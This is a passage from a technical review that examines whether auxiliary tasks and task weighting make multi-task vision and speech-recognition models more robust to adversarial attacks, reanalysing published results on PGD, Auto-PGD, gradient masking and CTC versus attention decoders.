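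The scale of the losses may partly explain this. Segmentation used cross-entropy, which can grow very large when a model is confidently wrong, while the other tasks used the average gap between predicted and true values. A task can dominate the joint loss because of its units, as depth may have done in the 2020 study, even if its output is not especially easy to corrupt.

The experiment also changes only the attacker's targets, not the trained network. It therefore shows that segmentation adds a lot to the joint loss, but not that training on segmentation makes the other tasks easier to attack. In the table of two-task models, adding segmentation reduced the vulnerability of Euclidean depth, surface normals and occlusion edges to PGD more than adding any of the other three partner tasks did, which suggests that training on segmentation makes some tasks harder to attack.

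### Choosing auxiliary tasks

Ghamizi and colleagues recommend adding auxiliary tasks that are less vulnerable than the main one. Their published figures allow a rough test of this rule, which is to predict from each task's vulnerability when trained alone whether adding it will help or harm another task. The prediction is right for 17 of the 20 task pairs under PGD, but for nine under Auto-PGD, which is no better than chance.

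Under the stronger attack, Auto-PGD, a task may also have no partner that makes it less vulnerable. All four partners made occlusion edges more vulnerable to this attack, although Ghamizi and colleagues say that every task they attacked had at least one partner that made it less vulnerable.

Testing every combination takes a lot of computation, so the researchers looked for less demanding measurements that could predict vulnerability. They compared three of these with the vulnerability of fully trained models, using Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

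| Cheap measurement | What it predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability after 50 epochs of training | Vulnerability after 150 epochs | 0.55 |
| Vulnerability with ResNet-18 | Vulnerability with ResNet-50 | 0.94 |
| Performance on clean images | Vulnerability | 0.98 |

The two high correlations seem to mix different main tasks. Their published p-values match a sample of 25, the number of results in a five-by-five grid of main tasks and partners, including each task alone. Vulnerability varies far more between main tasks than between partners. In the PGD table, every segmentation result is below 1 and every edge result is above 12.

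A measurement could therefore correlate highly with the real figures without using any information about the auxiliary task. Replacing each figure in the PGD table with its row's average gives a correlation of 0.96 with the real figures. Those averages cannot help anyone choose an auxiliary task, since every auxiliary task in a row gets the same value. A measurement should be judged on whether it ranks the auxiliary tasks correctly for a given main task.

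The smaller encoder may do poorly on that test despite its correlation of 0.94. With ResNet-18, nine of the 20 pairs were more vulnerable than the single-task model. If the 80% reported for the two larger encoders also holds for ResNet-50 alone, 16 of the 20 pairs were more vulnerable with that encoder. At least seven pairs would then have looked helpful with ResNet-18 but been harmful with ResNet-50.

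Clean performance has another problem as a guide to choosing an auxiliary task, because the relative measure of vulnerability divides by the clean error. If an auxiliary task lowers the clean error but does not change the error under attack, the model looks more vulnerable.

The 2020 scores from Mao and colleagues, which cover ten partner tasks for each of 11 main tasks, offer a separate check. For none of the main tasks was the partner with the best clean score also the most robust under attack. For depth, the best partner on clean images was reshading, but it gave the highest error under attack of the ten, higher than training on depth alone. For reshading, the best partner on clean images was the autoencoder, which was again the worst of the ten under attack.

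Models trained with the partners chosen this way beat the single-task model for eight of the 11 main tasks, or 73%. Since 80% of all pairs did so, picking partners at random would have worked about as well. These models used small auxiliary weights. Clean performance might be a better guide when the weights are equal, but that would need testing within each main task.

Early stopping has the lowest correlation, 0.55, even though the large differences between tasks raise this correlation too. Vulnerability must therefore change considerably between 50 and 150 epochs, which adds to the concern that the 2020 gains depended partly on when training stopped.

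All three correlations come from one collection of indoor photographs and a handful of related tasks. They could justify using a measurement that takes little compute to decide which task combinations to test first, provided it ranks the possible added tasks well for a given main task. They cannot replace an attack on the final model, and they give little reason to expect the same ranking for street scenes or speech.

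*GAT* (2023) covered a wider range of data than earlier work, testing six auxiliary tasks on five datasets. Some of the tasks were self-supervised, meaning they need no human labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. It reports better robustness than several existing methods, but it also trained its models on adversarial examples, so its results do not show which tasks would protect a model trained without them.

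### Segmentation with depth from video

The largest reported gain from a single auxiliary task comes from Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt's *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (2020), published a few months before Mao and colleagues' work. They trained a ResNet-18 encoder to segment Cityscapes images and, through self-supervision, to estimate depth from unlabelled video. The network predicted depth, a second network predicted how the camera moved, and they used both predictions to shift a neighbouring frame to match the current one. The remaining mismatch was the training loss. After training, they discarded the depth head and tested segmentation alone.

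Klingner and colleagues attacked a single-task model and a multi-task model with a single gradient step. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the single-task model kept 29.6% of its clean score and the multi-task model kept 52.2%. At 8/255, they kept 9.6% and 31.9%. The multi-task model also had a higher clean score (67.4 compared with 63.5), so at 4/255 it scored about 35 points and the single-task model scored about 19. Klingner and colleagues report that the multi-task model also had an advantage under PGD.

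This 16-point gain is far larger than the gain of about one point that Mao and colleagues found on Cityscapes. Depth had much more influence here, with 90% of the weight in the gradient that reached the encoder, compared with a weight of 0.001 in Mao and colleagues' work. But the multi-task model also saw images that the single-task model did not. Its depth task used 28,937 frames from KITTI, a separate collection of driving videos, while the segmentation task had only 2,975 labelled Cityscapes images. Both models trained on the same total number of images per step.

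Klingner and colleagues conclude that at least part of the benefit of multi-task training on clean images comes from the variety of the data. In one version of their model, they stopped the depth gradients from reaching the encoder, so the encoder could not learn from the depth task. The model still segmented clean images better than the single-task model did. They attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales the network's features using statistics from the current batch, because the batches now included KITTI frames.

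The robustness results also suggest that the data played a role. When Klingner and colleagues reduced depth's share of the encoder gradient from 90% to 70% or 40% on Cityscapes, the gain under the one-step attack stayed much the same. If learning depth were the main cause, such a large reduction might have changed the gain more. Attacking the version whose encoder received no depth gradients would help separate the two explanations, but they describe only its performance on clean images.

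Attacks can also help show which tasks are related. In *UniNet*, Gurulingan, Arani and Zonooz (2021) trained one network on five driving tasks and attacked its losses separately and in groups. Tasks about what objects are, such as detection and segmentation, interacted strongly with one another, as did tasks about distance. They studied how tasks relate rather than how robust the model is, and a closely related task may not be a good auxiliary task for robustness. Two tasks may be closely related because they rely on the same features, which could help them train together but could also let one perturbation damage both.

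## Can better task weights restore robustness?

If an auxiliary task makes a model easier to attack, one option is to keep the task but change its weight in training. Ghamizi and colleagues tried this in 2021 on the same pairs of Taskonomy tasks. It worked against PGD for every pair, including those that had done worse than a single-task model when the weights were equal, but most of the benefit disappeared against stronger attacks.

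### How one task comes to dominate

Training updates the encoder using the weighted sum of the tasks' parameter gradients. If the depth gradient has length 10 and the segmentation gradient has length 1, with equal weights the update depends mostly on depth. Setting the depth weight to 0.1 and the segmentation weight to 1 would make the two weighted gradients equal in length. Weights change only the length of a task's gradient, so they cannot make two opposed gradients point the same way. Methods that alter gradient directions aim to do that.

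A task can dominate an attack on the summed loss in the same way. Suppose a two-pixel image has input gradients of (1, 2) for the segmentation loss and (−5, 4) for the depth loss. Their sum is (−4, 6), so an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.01 lowers the first pixel and raises the second. To first order, the depth loss rises by 0.09 and the segmentation loss by only 0.01. If the attacker gives depth a weight of 0.1, the sum becomes (0.5, 2.4) and the attack raises both pixels. The segmentation loss then rises by 0.03, the most this budget allows, and the depth loss falls by 0.01.

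A task weight can affect a single-task attack only by changing the network during training. L-infinity PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, and multiplying a loss by a positive number does not change those signs.

Segmentation seems to have dominated the joint attacks in the 2021 experiment. In the equally weighted model of depth and segmentation, depth had a relative vulnerability of 5.74 when attacked alone and 1.99 when both tasks were attacked. Segmentation's vulnerability barely changed, at 0.86 when attacked alone and 0.85 when attacked jointly. When depth was paired with Euclidean depth, whose loss has a similar form, the joint attack did slightly more damage to depth than the single-task attack did (5.42 compared with 5.28). A low score under a joint attack may therefore mean only that the attack used its perturbation budget on the other task.

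*Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) describes the same difficulty in attacks meant to fool several models at once. In its experiments, one input gradient overwhelming the others was a bigger obstacle than gradients pointing in opposite directions.

### GradNorm

Researchers developed ways of balancing tasks well before anyone tested them as a defence. *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) adjusts the task weights at every training step so that all tasks learn at similar rates.

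1. For each task, divide the current loss by the loss at the start of training. A high ratio means the task is learning slowly.
2. Divide each ratio by the average ratio across tasks, which gives the task's relative rate.
3. Measure the length of each task's weighted parameter gradient, usually at the last layer that all tasks share, and take the average length.
4. Set a target length for each task, equal to that average times the relative rate raised to a power α. A larger α corrects differences in learning speed more forcefully.
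5. Move the weights so that the gradient lengths approach their targets, then rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks.

Suppose the segmentation loss has fallen from 2.0 to 0.8 and the depth loss from 4.0 to 3.2. The ratios of current to initial loss are 0.4 and 0.8, and dividing each by their average, 0.6, gives relative rates of 0.67 and 1.33. If the weighted gradients have lengths 1 and 5, their average is 3, and with α = 1 the target lengths are 2 for segmentation and 4 for depth. Depth has the larger target because it is learning more slowly, but its gradient is above that target, so GradNorm lowers the weight of depth and raises that of segmentation.

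In a small demonstration, Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues trained a network on two tasks that were identical except that one's outputs were 100 times as large. With equal weights, the larger task kept the network from learning the smaller one, and GradNorm corrected this by raising the smaller task's weight. On NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs, GradNorm lowered the segmentation error from 70.1 with equal weights to 67.8, and the depth error from 0.944 to 0.925 metres. These errors were measured on clean images, where better balance can improve a model's accuracy without making it any harder to attack.

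### Optimised weights against PGD

Ghamizi and colleagues trained with fixed weights instead of GradNorm. Taskonomy's creators had published these weights for each combination of tasks, choosing them to stop any one task from dominating training. Nobody had tuned them for robustness, so the comparison avoids the selection problem in the 2020 study, but it doesn't show whether weights tuned against a strong attack would do better.

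The table gives relative task vulnerability for two main tasks, where lower is better. WGD is an attack that Ghamizi and colleagues designed for multi-task models.

| Main task and training | PGD | Auto-PGD | WGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth alone | 5.61 | 23.88 | 13.57 |
| Depth with segmentation, equal weights | 5.74 | 17.17 | 12.86 |
| Depth with segmentation, optimised weights | 1.25 | 18.27 | 12.66 |
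| Segmentation alone | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Segmentation with depth, equal weights | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Segmentation with depth, optimised weights | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Under PGD, optimised weights cut the vulnerability of depth from 5.74 to 1.25. Adding any partner task made segmentation more vulnerable under equal weights but less vulnerable under optimised weights, where it scored between 0.52 and 0.58. Across all 20 pairs, the optimised model had a lower vulnerability score than both the equally weighted and single-task models. The gains for surface normals were small, at most 11% over equal weights.

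Ghamizi and colleagues explain these gains by arguing that PGD mainly targets whichever task contributes most to the loss, and that the new weights reduce that task's influence. This could apply to a joint attack, but it doesn't explain the figures in the table, because those PGD attacks used only one task's loss.

### What Auto-PGD changes

Under Auto-PGD the advantage for depth disappeared, with scores of 17.17 for equal weights and 18.27 for optimised ones. Auto-PGD follows the same gradients as PGD but varies its step size. Croce and Hein (2020) designed it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* after finding that a fixed step size often leaves PGD stuck at a poor solution, however many steps it takes.

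Auto-PGD starts with steps twice as long as the budget, so that it can cross the whole permitted region, and carries part of each move over into the next. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if the loss rose in fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. By contrast, the PGD attack in the 2021 study took 25 steps of 2/255 each, regardless of how the loss changed.

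Auto-PGD is usually only slightly stronger than PGD. Across the 43 robustly trained image classifiers that Croce and Hein compared, average accuracy was 54.84% under the PGD variant that was most often strongest and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. For the depth model with optimised task weights, however, relative vulnerability was almost fifteen times as high under Auto-PGD as under PGD. Classification accuracy and relative depth error are different measures, but a gap that large suggests that PGD missed most of the model's vulnerability.

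Across tasks, PGD tended to miss more of the vulnerability where the optimised weights seemed to help more against it. For the two depth tasks, Auto-PGD scores were between 2.5 and 3.9 times the PGD scores with equal weights, depending on the partner task, and between 6.5 and 14.6 times with optimised weights. For occlusion edges, the ratio rose from nine or ten to between 14 and 47. For surface normals, where the new weights had hardly helped against PGD, it stayed at about two.

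Optimised weights gave a lower Auto-PGD score than equal weights in 11 of the 20 pairs, a higher score in eight and the same score in one. Some of these differences are probably noise. A single-task model has no second task to balance, so it should score the same in both halves of the experiment, yet the model trained only on edges scored 81.77 in one half and 68.06 in the other. The scores for the model trained only on surface normals differed by about 3%, and the apparent gains from reweighting for surface normals were only 3% to 5%.

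The increase from 17.17 to 18.27 is not good evidence that reweighting did harm, because a change in clean error could also account for it. If the optimised weights lowered the clean depth error by about 6%, the two scores would correspond to the same error under attack.

The evidence for pairing depth estimation with segmentation is stronger than the evidence for adjusting the task weights. Under Auto-PGD, depth estimation was less vulnerable when trained with segmentation than when trained alone, whichever weights Ghamizi and colleagues used.

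### An attack that reweights the tasks

Weighted gradient descent (WGD) takes its idea from GradNorm. At each step of the attack, it divides a task's current loss by its loss on the clean image, compares that ratio with the average across tasks, and uses the result to weight the task's input gradient. The weights are meant to make the attack harm every targeted task, including those that contribute little to the summed loss.

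The published definition seems to work against that aim. A high ratio marks a task that is lagging behind in training, when losses fall, but one that is already damaged during an attack, when losses rise. If the segmentation loss has gone from 0.8 to 4.0 and the depth loss from 2.0 to 3.0, the ratios are 5 and 1.5. WGD as defined would then multiply the segmentation gradient by 1.54 and the depth gradient by 0.46, putting more weight on segmentation even though it is already the more damaged task. Ghamizi and colleagues write that a smaller ratio means a task is faster to perturb, which would be true only if losses fell under attack. To spread the damage, the attack would have to use the inverse of the ratio.

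WGD still did far more damage than PGD, but balancing the tasks cannot be the whole reason. With only one task to attack, the relative rate is always 1, so the weighting has no effect. Yet the score rose from 5.61 under PGD to 13.57 under WGD for the model trained only on depth, and from 22.57 to 90.19 for the one trained only on edges. The two attacks must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps in the number or size of their steps. The WGD results confirm that the original PGD attack was too weak, but they do not show that an attacker needs to rebalance the tasks.

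Even so, a second strong attack is useful, because WGD did more damage than Auto-PGD to nine of the 20 optimised models, including all four that had surface normals as the main task. When the higher of the two scores is used for each pair, optimised weights beat equal weights in only seven of 20 cases, and the small gains for surface normals become losses.

### Gradient masking or protection from weak attackers

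Ghamizi and colleagues attribute the PGD result to gradient masking, and the evidence supports this explanation. Auto-PGD found highly damaging perturbations for models that had appeared robust under PGD, so optimising the task weights must have made those perturbations harder for PGD to find without making them less harmful.

How the weights would do this is less clear. Croce and Hein show that scale can mask gradients in a classifier. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of its cross-entropy loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero. Dividing the network's raw class scores by a constant leaves every decision unchanged and lets PGD work again. Something similar might happen in segmentation, which also uses cross-entropy. The depth task in the 2021 study used the average absolute error, whose gradient does not shrink in this way. Its loss may instead have become so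 uneven that fixed steps kept overshooting, which smaller steps would fix.

Athalye and colleagues suggest useful checks, such as comparing PGD with attacks that use no gradients, but the main 2021 results include none for the reweighted models. Another simple test would be to craft adversarial images on the equally weighted model and feed them to the optimised one. If these images did more damage than PGD run directly on the optimised model, that would show its gradients were misleading the attack.

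Optimised weights protect against the particular PGD attack in the experiment, but an attacker could easily get around this protection by switching to Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD needs the same computation per step as PGD, and its only setting is the number of steps. The attacker would not have to know that the defender had changed the task weights.

A better argument for reweighting is that the strong attacks may have been too strong to reveal a difference. The relative measure has a ceiling for segmentation, so scores near 0.9 could mean that Auto-PGD ruined every segmentation model's output regardless of the task weights. Running Auto-PGD at smaller budgets, such as 1/255 and 2/255, would show whether the optimised models resist weaker attacks better. However, the measure has no such ceiling for depth, and the optimised model still showed no advantage on that task.

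Weighting training examples instead of tasks has led to a similar result. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed giving more weight to examples close to the boundary between classes. The paper acknowledges that the method defends very well against PGD but less well against some other attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) then found that the trained model was vulnerable to an attack that rescales its class scores. This is a further reason not to judge a weighting scheme by PGD alone, though it does not prove that the same mechanism affected multi-task models.

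### Does every task have a partner that helps?

After ruling out weights as a defence, Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the only viable way to make a multi-task model more robust is to add less vulnerable auxiliary tasks. In support, they say that under both strong attacks, every main task has at least one multi-task model that is less vulnerable than its single-task model. This claim can be checked for Auto-PGD in the table, which uses the best of the four auxiliary tasks for each main task.

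| Task attacked | Alone (equal-weight tests) | Best partner, equal weights | Alone (optimised-weight tests) | Best partner, optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Depth | 23.88 | 13.50 | 23.19 | 13.08 |
| Euclidean depth | 20.15 | 15.08 | 18.29 | 20.72 |
| Surface normals | 19.02 | 12.99 | 18.49 | 12.35 |
| Occlusion edges | 81.77 | 135.4 | 68.06 | 78.65 |

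With optimised weights, edges again did best alone, though the best pair's score of 78.65 falls between the two scores for edges alone. No partner task helped Euclidean depth either once the weights were optimised. Under WGD, no partner task improved on segmentation alone. The best pair tied with it at 0.90 with equal weights, and all four pairs did worse with optimised weights.

The results for depth and surface normals do support the claim, with reductions of between 30% and 45% when each is paired with its best partner in the table. But picking the best of four partners after seeing the results favours the multi-task models, as did Mao and colleagues' choice of the better of two auxiliary weights. Someone choosing a partner before the attack could expect a smaller reduction.

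Ghamizi and colleagues concluded in their October 2021 preprint that adjusting the task weights can improve robustness. They removed that sentence from the conference version, whose results under strong attacks do not support it.

### Testing a weighting scheme properly

A fair test should attack each task separately, since a dominant loss can shield the others in a joint attack. It should use Auto-PGD or an attack at least as strong, along with one that needs no gradients, and record the largest error any of them causes on each image. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack, a package of four attacks, as the minimum test for any new defence. Parts of it rely on class scores, so researchers would have to adapt it for outputs such as depth, but Auto-PGD's way of choosing steps works with any loss that has a gradient.

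Each result also needs the error on clean inputs listed beside the error under attack, both in the task's own units. Retraining every model a few times would help, because scores varied considerably for models trained only on the edge task.

No published study, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have tested newer weighting methods against an adaptive attack. *Robust Analysis of Multi-Task Learning Efficiency* (2024) describes several that followed GradNorm. Dynamic Weight Average sets weights by how quickly each loss is falling, and FAMO tries to maximise the smallest relative improvement among the tasks.

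The closest recent experiment is in *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (2026), which trained networks to recognise two or three handwritten digits in one image. Models trained with existing MGDA solvers, which combine the tasks' gradients into a shared update, were less robust than models trained with the paper's own methods. But the attack took only a single step along the summed gradient, so it had both weaknesses of the 2021 tests: one task can dominate the joint loss, and the search may miss damaging perturbations. The results therefore can't be used to distinguish real robustness from masking.

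Other recent work does not settle whether better task weights restore robustness. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) tested its models with AutoAttack, but its weights balance types of attack in training, not tasks. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, still describe finding the least vulnerable combination of tasks as an open problem. Their defence flags an image when object detection and segmentation disagree. They tested this defence against 40-step PGD aimed at one model at a time, whereas an adaptive attacker would try to fool both models in the same way so that their outputs still agreed.

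## Why can a speech recogniser lose robustness through one of its own output heads?

The vision models used task weights only during training. Many speech recognisers also use weights at inference, when the finished model is running, to combine the scores that two heads give to transcripts of the same recording. In 2022 Das and Chau found that one of these heads made the combined transcript much easier to attack. Using that head in training but not at inference made the recogniser harder to attack than one trained with a single head.

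### Two heads and two sets of weights

In a hybrid recogniser, the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) head processes audio in short slices called frames. For each frame, it gives a probability to every unit of text and to a blank, which means no output. The recogniser produces a transcript by merging adjacent repeats and then deleting the blanks. With three frames, the sequences "a, a, t", "a, t, t", "a, t, blank", "a, blank, t" and "blank, a, t" all produce "at", so the probability of "at" is the sum of their five probabilities. The head's probabilities for one frame don't depend on which units are chosen for the others.

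The attention decoder uses the text it has produced so far to select which audio frames to draw on for the next unit. This lets it learn which words tend to follow one another, but nothing makes it move through the recording in order. *Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition using Multi-task Learning* (2016) reported that attention models did poorly in noise and were hard to train on long recordings for this reason. Adding CTC as a second training task cut the character error rate by 5.4% to 14.6% relative to models with one head. The CTC loss allows only alignments in which speech and text run in the same order. *Advances in Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2017) reported that this helps the model find the right alignment sooner.

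The two heads can have different weights in training and at inference. *Decoupled Structure for Improved Adaptability of End-to-End Models* (2023) writes the training loss and the inference score as

L = γL_CTC + (1 − γ)L_attention

S = μS_CTC + (1 − μ)S_attention

where each score S is a log-probability. Changing γ means retraining the model, as *Integrating Source-channel and Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (2019) points out, while changing μ only means transcribing the recordings again. A recogniser trained with γ = 0.5 can run with μ = 0. Its encoder has still learned from the CTC loss, but the CTC head no longer affects the transcript.

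### The 2022 experiment

Das and Chau fine-tuned a public hybrid recogniser on about 260,000 English recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' speech. The speakers had reported their own accents. The encoder was a 12-block conformer, which combines attention with convolution, and both transcript heads used a vocabulary of 5,000 word pieces. A third head averaged the encoder's features over the whole recording and classified the accent with about 90% accuracy.

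They attacked about 1,000 test recordings using targeted PGD with an L2 budget of 2.0 and a step size of 0.05. The attack gave each transcript head the same weight as the recogniser did at inference, so when μ = 0, both ignored the CTC head.

The table gives AdvTWER (higher is better for the defender) after 2,000 steps for models trained without the accent task.

| CTC weight in training | Same CTC weight at inference | CTC head dropped at inference |
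|---|---|---|
| 0 (decoder alone) | 49.79 | 49.79 |
| 0.3 | 19.22 | 60.15 |
| 0.5 | 20.40 | 63.29 |
| 0.7 | 36.99 | 60.56 |
| 1 (CTC alone) | 7.14 | – |

CTC alone was by far the easiest to attack. Its output differed from the attacker's sentence by only about 7 words in 100. A model trained and run with both heads was more robust than CTC alone, but much less robust than the decoder alone. Adding CTC to a decoder to improve accuracy, and using it in the normal way, would have reduced robustness by 29 points at a weight of 0.5.

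The two scores in the 0.5 row come from the same trained network, so dropping the CTC head raised the score by 43 points without changing the encoder. Joint training added 13.5 points, the difference between 63.29 and the 49.79 of the decoder trained alone. At the other two weights, it added between 10 and 11 points.

Das and Chau's largest reported improvement, 59.90 points, compares their best model with CTC alone. The decoder trained alone was already 42.65 points better than CTC alone, so about 70% of the 59.90-point improvement comes from choosing a different head. Their best model was 17.25 points better than the decoder alone.

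### Are CTC's peaked outputs to blame?

Das and Chau suggest that the CTC head is vulnerable because its outputs are sharply peaked. A trained CTC head tends to give nearly all the probability in each frame to one output, which is a blank in most frames and text in brief spikes. An attacker might exploit this to make the head give a wrong answer such high probability that it outweighs the decoder's answer.

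Suppose, as a simplified example, that the speaker says "stop" and the attacker wants the recogniser to output "lorem". The decoder gives "stop" a probability of 0.90 and "lorem" 0.01, but the attack has made the CTC head give "lorem" 0.999 and "stop" 0.0001. With equal weights, the combined log scores are −2.30 for "lorem" and −4.66 for "stop", so the recogniser outputs "lorem". If the CTC head's probabilities were less extreme, at 0.8 for "lorem" and 0.1 for "stop", the scores would be −2.41 and −1.20, and the recogniser would output "stop".

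Das and Chau did not test this explanation, and one of their results is difficult to reconcile with it. In the example with the very confident CTC head, lowering the CTC weight to 0.3 would make "stop" win, with −2.84 against −3.22. A smaller CTC weight should therefore protect the recogniser, but the model with a weight of 0.3 was easier to attack than the one with 0.7 at every number of steps. Das and Chau take this to mean that even a lightly trained CTC head with little influence can overpower the decoder. However, they changed the training and inference weights together, so either could have caused the result. Running one trained model at several inference weights would separate the two effects. Training the CTC head with a penalty on overconfidence, which they propose as future work, would test the explanation more directly.

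The attacker's mock-Latin target sentences may also have favoured the decoder. A decoder trained on English has learned that such words rarely follow one another. The CTC head has learned less of this because it scores each frame separately. Repeating the attack with ordinary English sentences would show how much of the decoder's advantage depends on the Latin.

### Adding accent classification

Das and Chau also trained the decoder with the accent task and without CTC. After 2,000 steps, the decoder alone scored 49.79. With the accent task added, the score was 51.23 when transcription had a weight of 0.8, 57.75 at 0.7, 55.61 at 0.6 and 50.43 at 0.5, the last being about the same as the decoder alone. At 0.9 the score was 47.28, and the model was worse than the decoder alone at every number of steps. Giving the accent task a small weight therefore seems to have done slight harm, unless the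 difference is chance variation between training runs.

They then trained all three heads, giving transcription a weight of 0.7, and dropped the CTC head at inference. The table compares these models with those trained without the accent task.

| CTC's share of the transcription loss | AdvTWER without accent task | AdvTWER with accent task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.79 | 57.75 |
| 0.3 | 60.15 | 56.57 |
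| 0.5 | 63.29 | 67.04 |
| 0.7 | 60.56 | 65.79 |

The best score, 67.04, came from training all three heads, but the accent task did not help consistently once CTC was part of training. Adding it raised the score by 3.75 points at one weight and 5.23 at another, but lowered it by 3.58 at the third, for an average gain of 1.8 points. CTC, which does the same job as the decoder, was the more useful auxiliary task. Adding CTC to the decoder gained at least 10 points at every weight tested, while adding the accent task gained at most 8. Das and Chau conclude that tasks with different meanings, such as transcription and accent classification, give the most robust models when trained together, but their figures support a weaker claim.

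Reversing the gradient of the accent task, so that the encoder learns to discard accent information, would test whether that information itself matters. If this gave a similar gain in robustness, the encoder's knowledge of accents could not be the reason for the gain. Adi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2018) made the same comparison for speaker identity in *To Reverse the Gradient or Not*, training a recogniser either to identify the speaker as a second task or to discard speaker information by reversing that task's gradient. They ran no attacks, and "adversarial learning" in their paper refers to the gradient reversal. On clean test speech, the word error rate was 5.9% without the extra task, between 5.7% and 5.9% with it, and between 5.6% and 5.8% with the gradient reversed. Adi and colleagues suggest that both methods simply constrain the network.

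### How strong is the evidence for dropping the head?

The attack was still improving at 2,000 steps, so the gain is best read as a delay. The best three-head model ends at a score of 67.04 after 2,000 steps. Judging by its scores at 1,000 and 1,500 steps, the decoder trained alone falls to that level after roughly 1,200. By this estimate, multi-task training made the attacker take about 1.7 times as many steps. The gap between the two models was still widening at 2,000 steps, but only a longer attack could show whether the three-head model would eventually do as badly.

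Das and Chau reported no adaptive attack. An attacker with full access to the model could still use the CTC head's gradients after the recogniser has stopped using the head. If the defender deleted the head, the attacker could train a new one on the same encoder. Changing the features enough to make the CTC head output the target might also bring the decoder's output closer to that target.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran a similar test on two recognisers whose encoders had learned from both losses, attacking each one's CTC head and decoder separately. One recogniser was a transformer, and the other used LSTM layers, an older design that processes audio in sequence. Perturbing a recording to disrupt the LSTM model's CTC head also disrupted its decoder, raising the decoder's word error rate to 121%. Perturbations meant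 to produce a particular sentence transferred poorly, and the decoder's output had an 85.8% error rate against that sentence. Dropping the CTC head may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who only wants to ruin the transcript. The evidence for targeted attacks is more encouraging, but it does not cover attacks that use both heads' gradients together.

Das and Chau also give no word error rate on unattacked recordings for the three-head model with the best robustness score. Readers need that figure to judge the gain, because a recogniser that transcribes badly can also score well on AdvTWER. The reported rates on unattacked recordings are 20.85% for CTC alone, 16.62% for the decoder alone and 15.86% for a decoder trained with the accent task at a transcription weight of 0.8.

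They tested 11 multi-task models and reported results from a single training run of each. They also chose the 0.7 transcription weight for the three-head models because it had done well under attack. These choices probably matter little to the 43-point effect of dropping CTC, because that effect is so large, but the few points credited to the accent task are much less certain. All the results come from one dataset, one pretrained recogniser and two accents, and no one appears to have published a replication.

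### The weaker head depends on the attack

Olivier and Raj also used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the recogniser output a chosen sentence. Each time the attack succeeds, it lowers the limit on the perturbation's size. They ran it for up to 5,000 steps on 100 recordings and measured the result by signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the speech with that of the perturbation. The perturbation's L2 norm is a tenth of the speech's at 20 decibels and a hundredth at 40 decibels, so a higher ratio means that a smaller perturbation was enough.

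| Encoder and head | Clean word error rate (%) | Attack success (%) | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, CTC head | 6.15 | 91 | 23 |
| LSTM, attention decoder | 5.02 | 66 | 14 |
| Transformer, CTC head | 5.88 | 100 | 40 |
| Transformer, attention decoder | 4.11 | 100 | 37 |

The CTC head was weaker than the decoder on both encoders, as in Das and Chau's experiment. But on the transformer, the attack succeeded on every recording through either head, and the decoder required a perturbation only about 1.4 times as large as the CTC head did. Olivier and Raj suspect that the decoder's apparent advantage under PGD comes from gradient masking, since decoding adds layers for the gradient to pass through. The Carlini-Wagner attack is better at getting around such problems. The conformer recogniser also has a transformer decoder, so that decoder's advantage over CTC might also shrink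 under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

*Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech* (Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer, 2024) reports a different order among four separately built recognisers, each tested on 300 recordings with up to 3,000 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack. When the models were trained without added noise, the attack took 155 steps on average to first produce the attacker's sentence from a CTC model built on wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech encoder. It took 454 and 107 steps for two attention models, and only 19 for a transformer. The perturbations for the transformer were also the quietest, with a peak about 11 times smaller relative to the speech than those for the CTC model. Choosing a recogniser without a CTC head therefore does not guarantee better robustness, though CTC may still be the weaker head when everything else is equal, because these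 recognisers also differ in their encoders, pretraining and language models.

Attention decoders have their own serious weakness to universal perturbations, where one sound has to work on any recording. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) trained an attention model and a CTC model with the same conformer encoder design. For each, they looked for a four-second sound that would make the model output nothing when mixed into the start of a recording. This worked on 99.35% of clean test recordings for the attention model and 3.28% for the CTC model. When the target was "thank you", the figures were 98.74% and zero. The sounds could be loud enough for anyone to notice, so this attack was much less restricted than the one on the hybrid recogniser.

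Lu and colleagues found that the sound kept the attention model focused on the first few seconds, and the model then output the target and stopped. A CTC head has to account for every frame, so it still produces text for the speech that follows the sound. Under a universal attack designed only to cause errors, CTC had a higher word error rate than the attention model (106.1% compared with 76.0%). Dropping the CTC head could therefore protect a recogniser from a perturbation made for one recording but leave it more vulnerable to a sound that silences every recording.

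### What the CTC head contributes at inference

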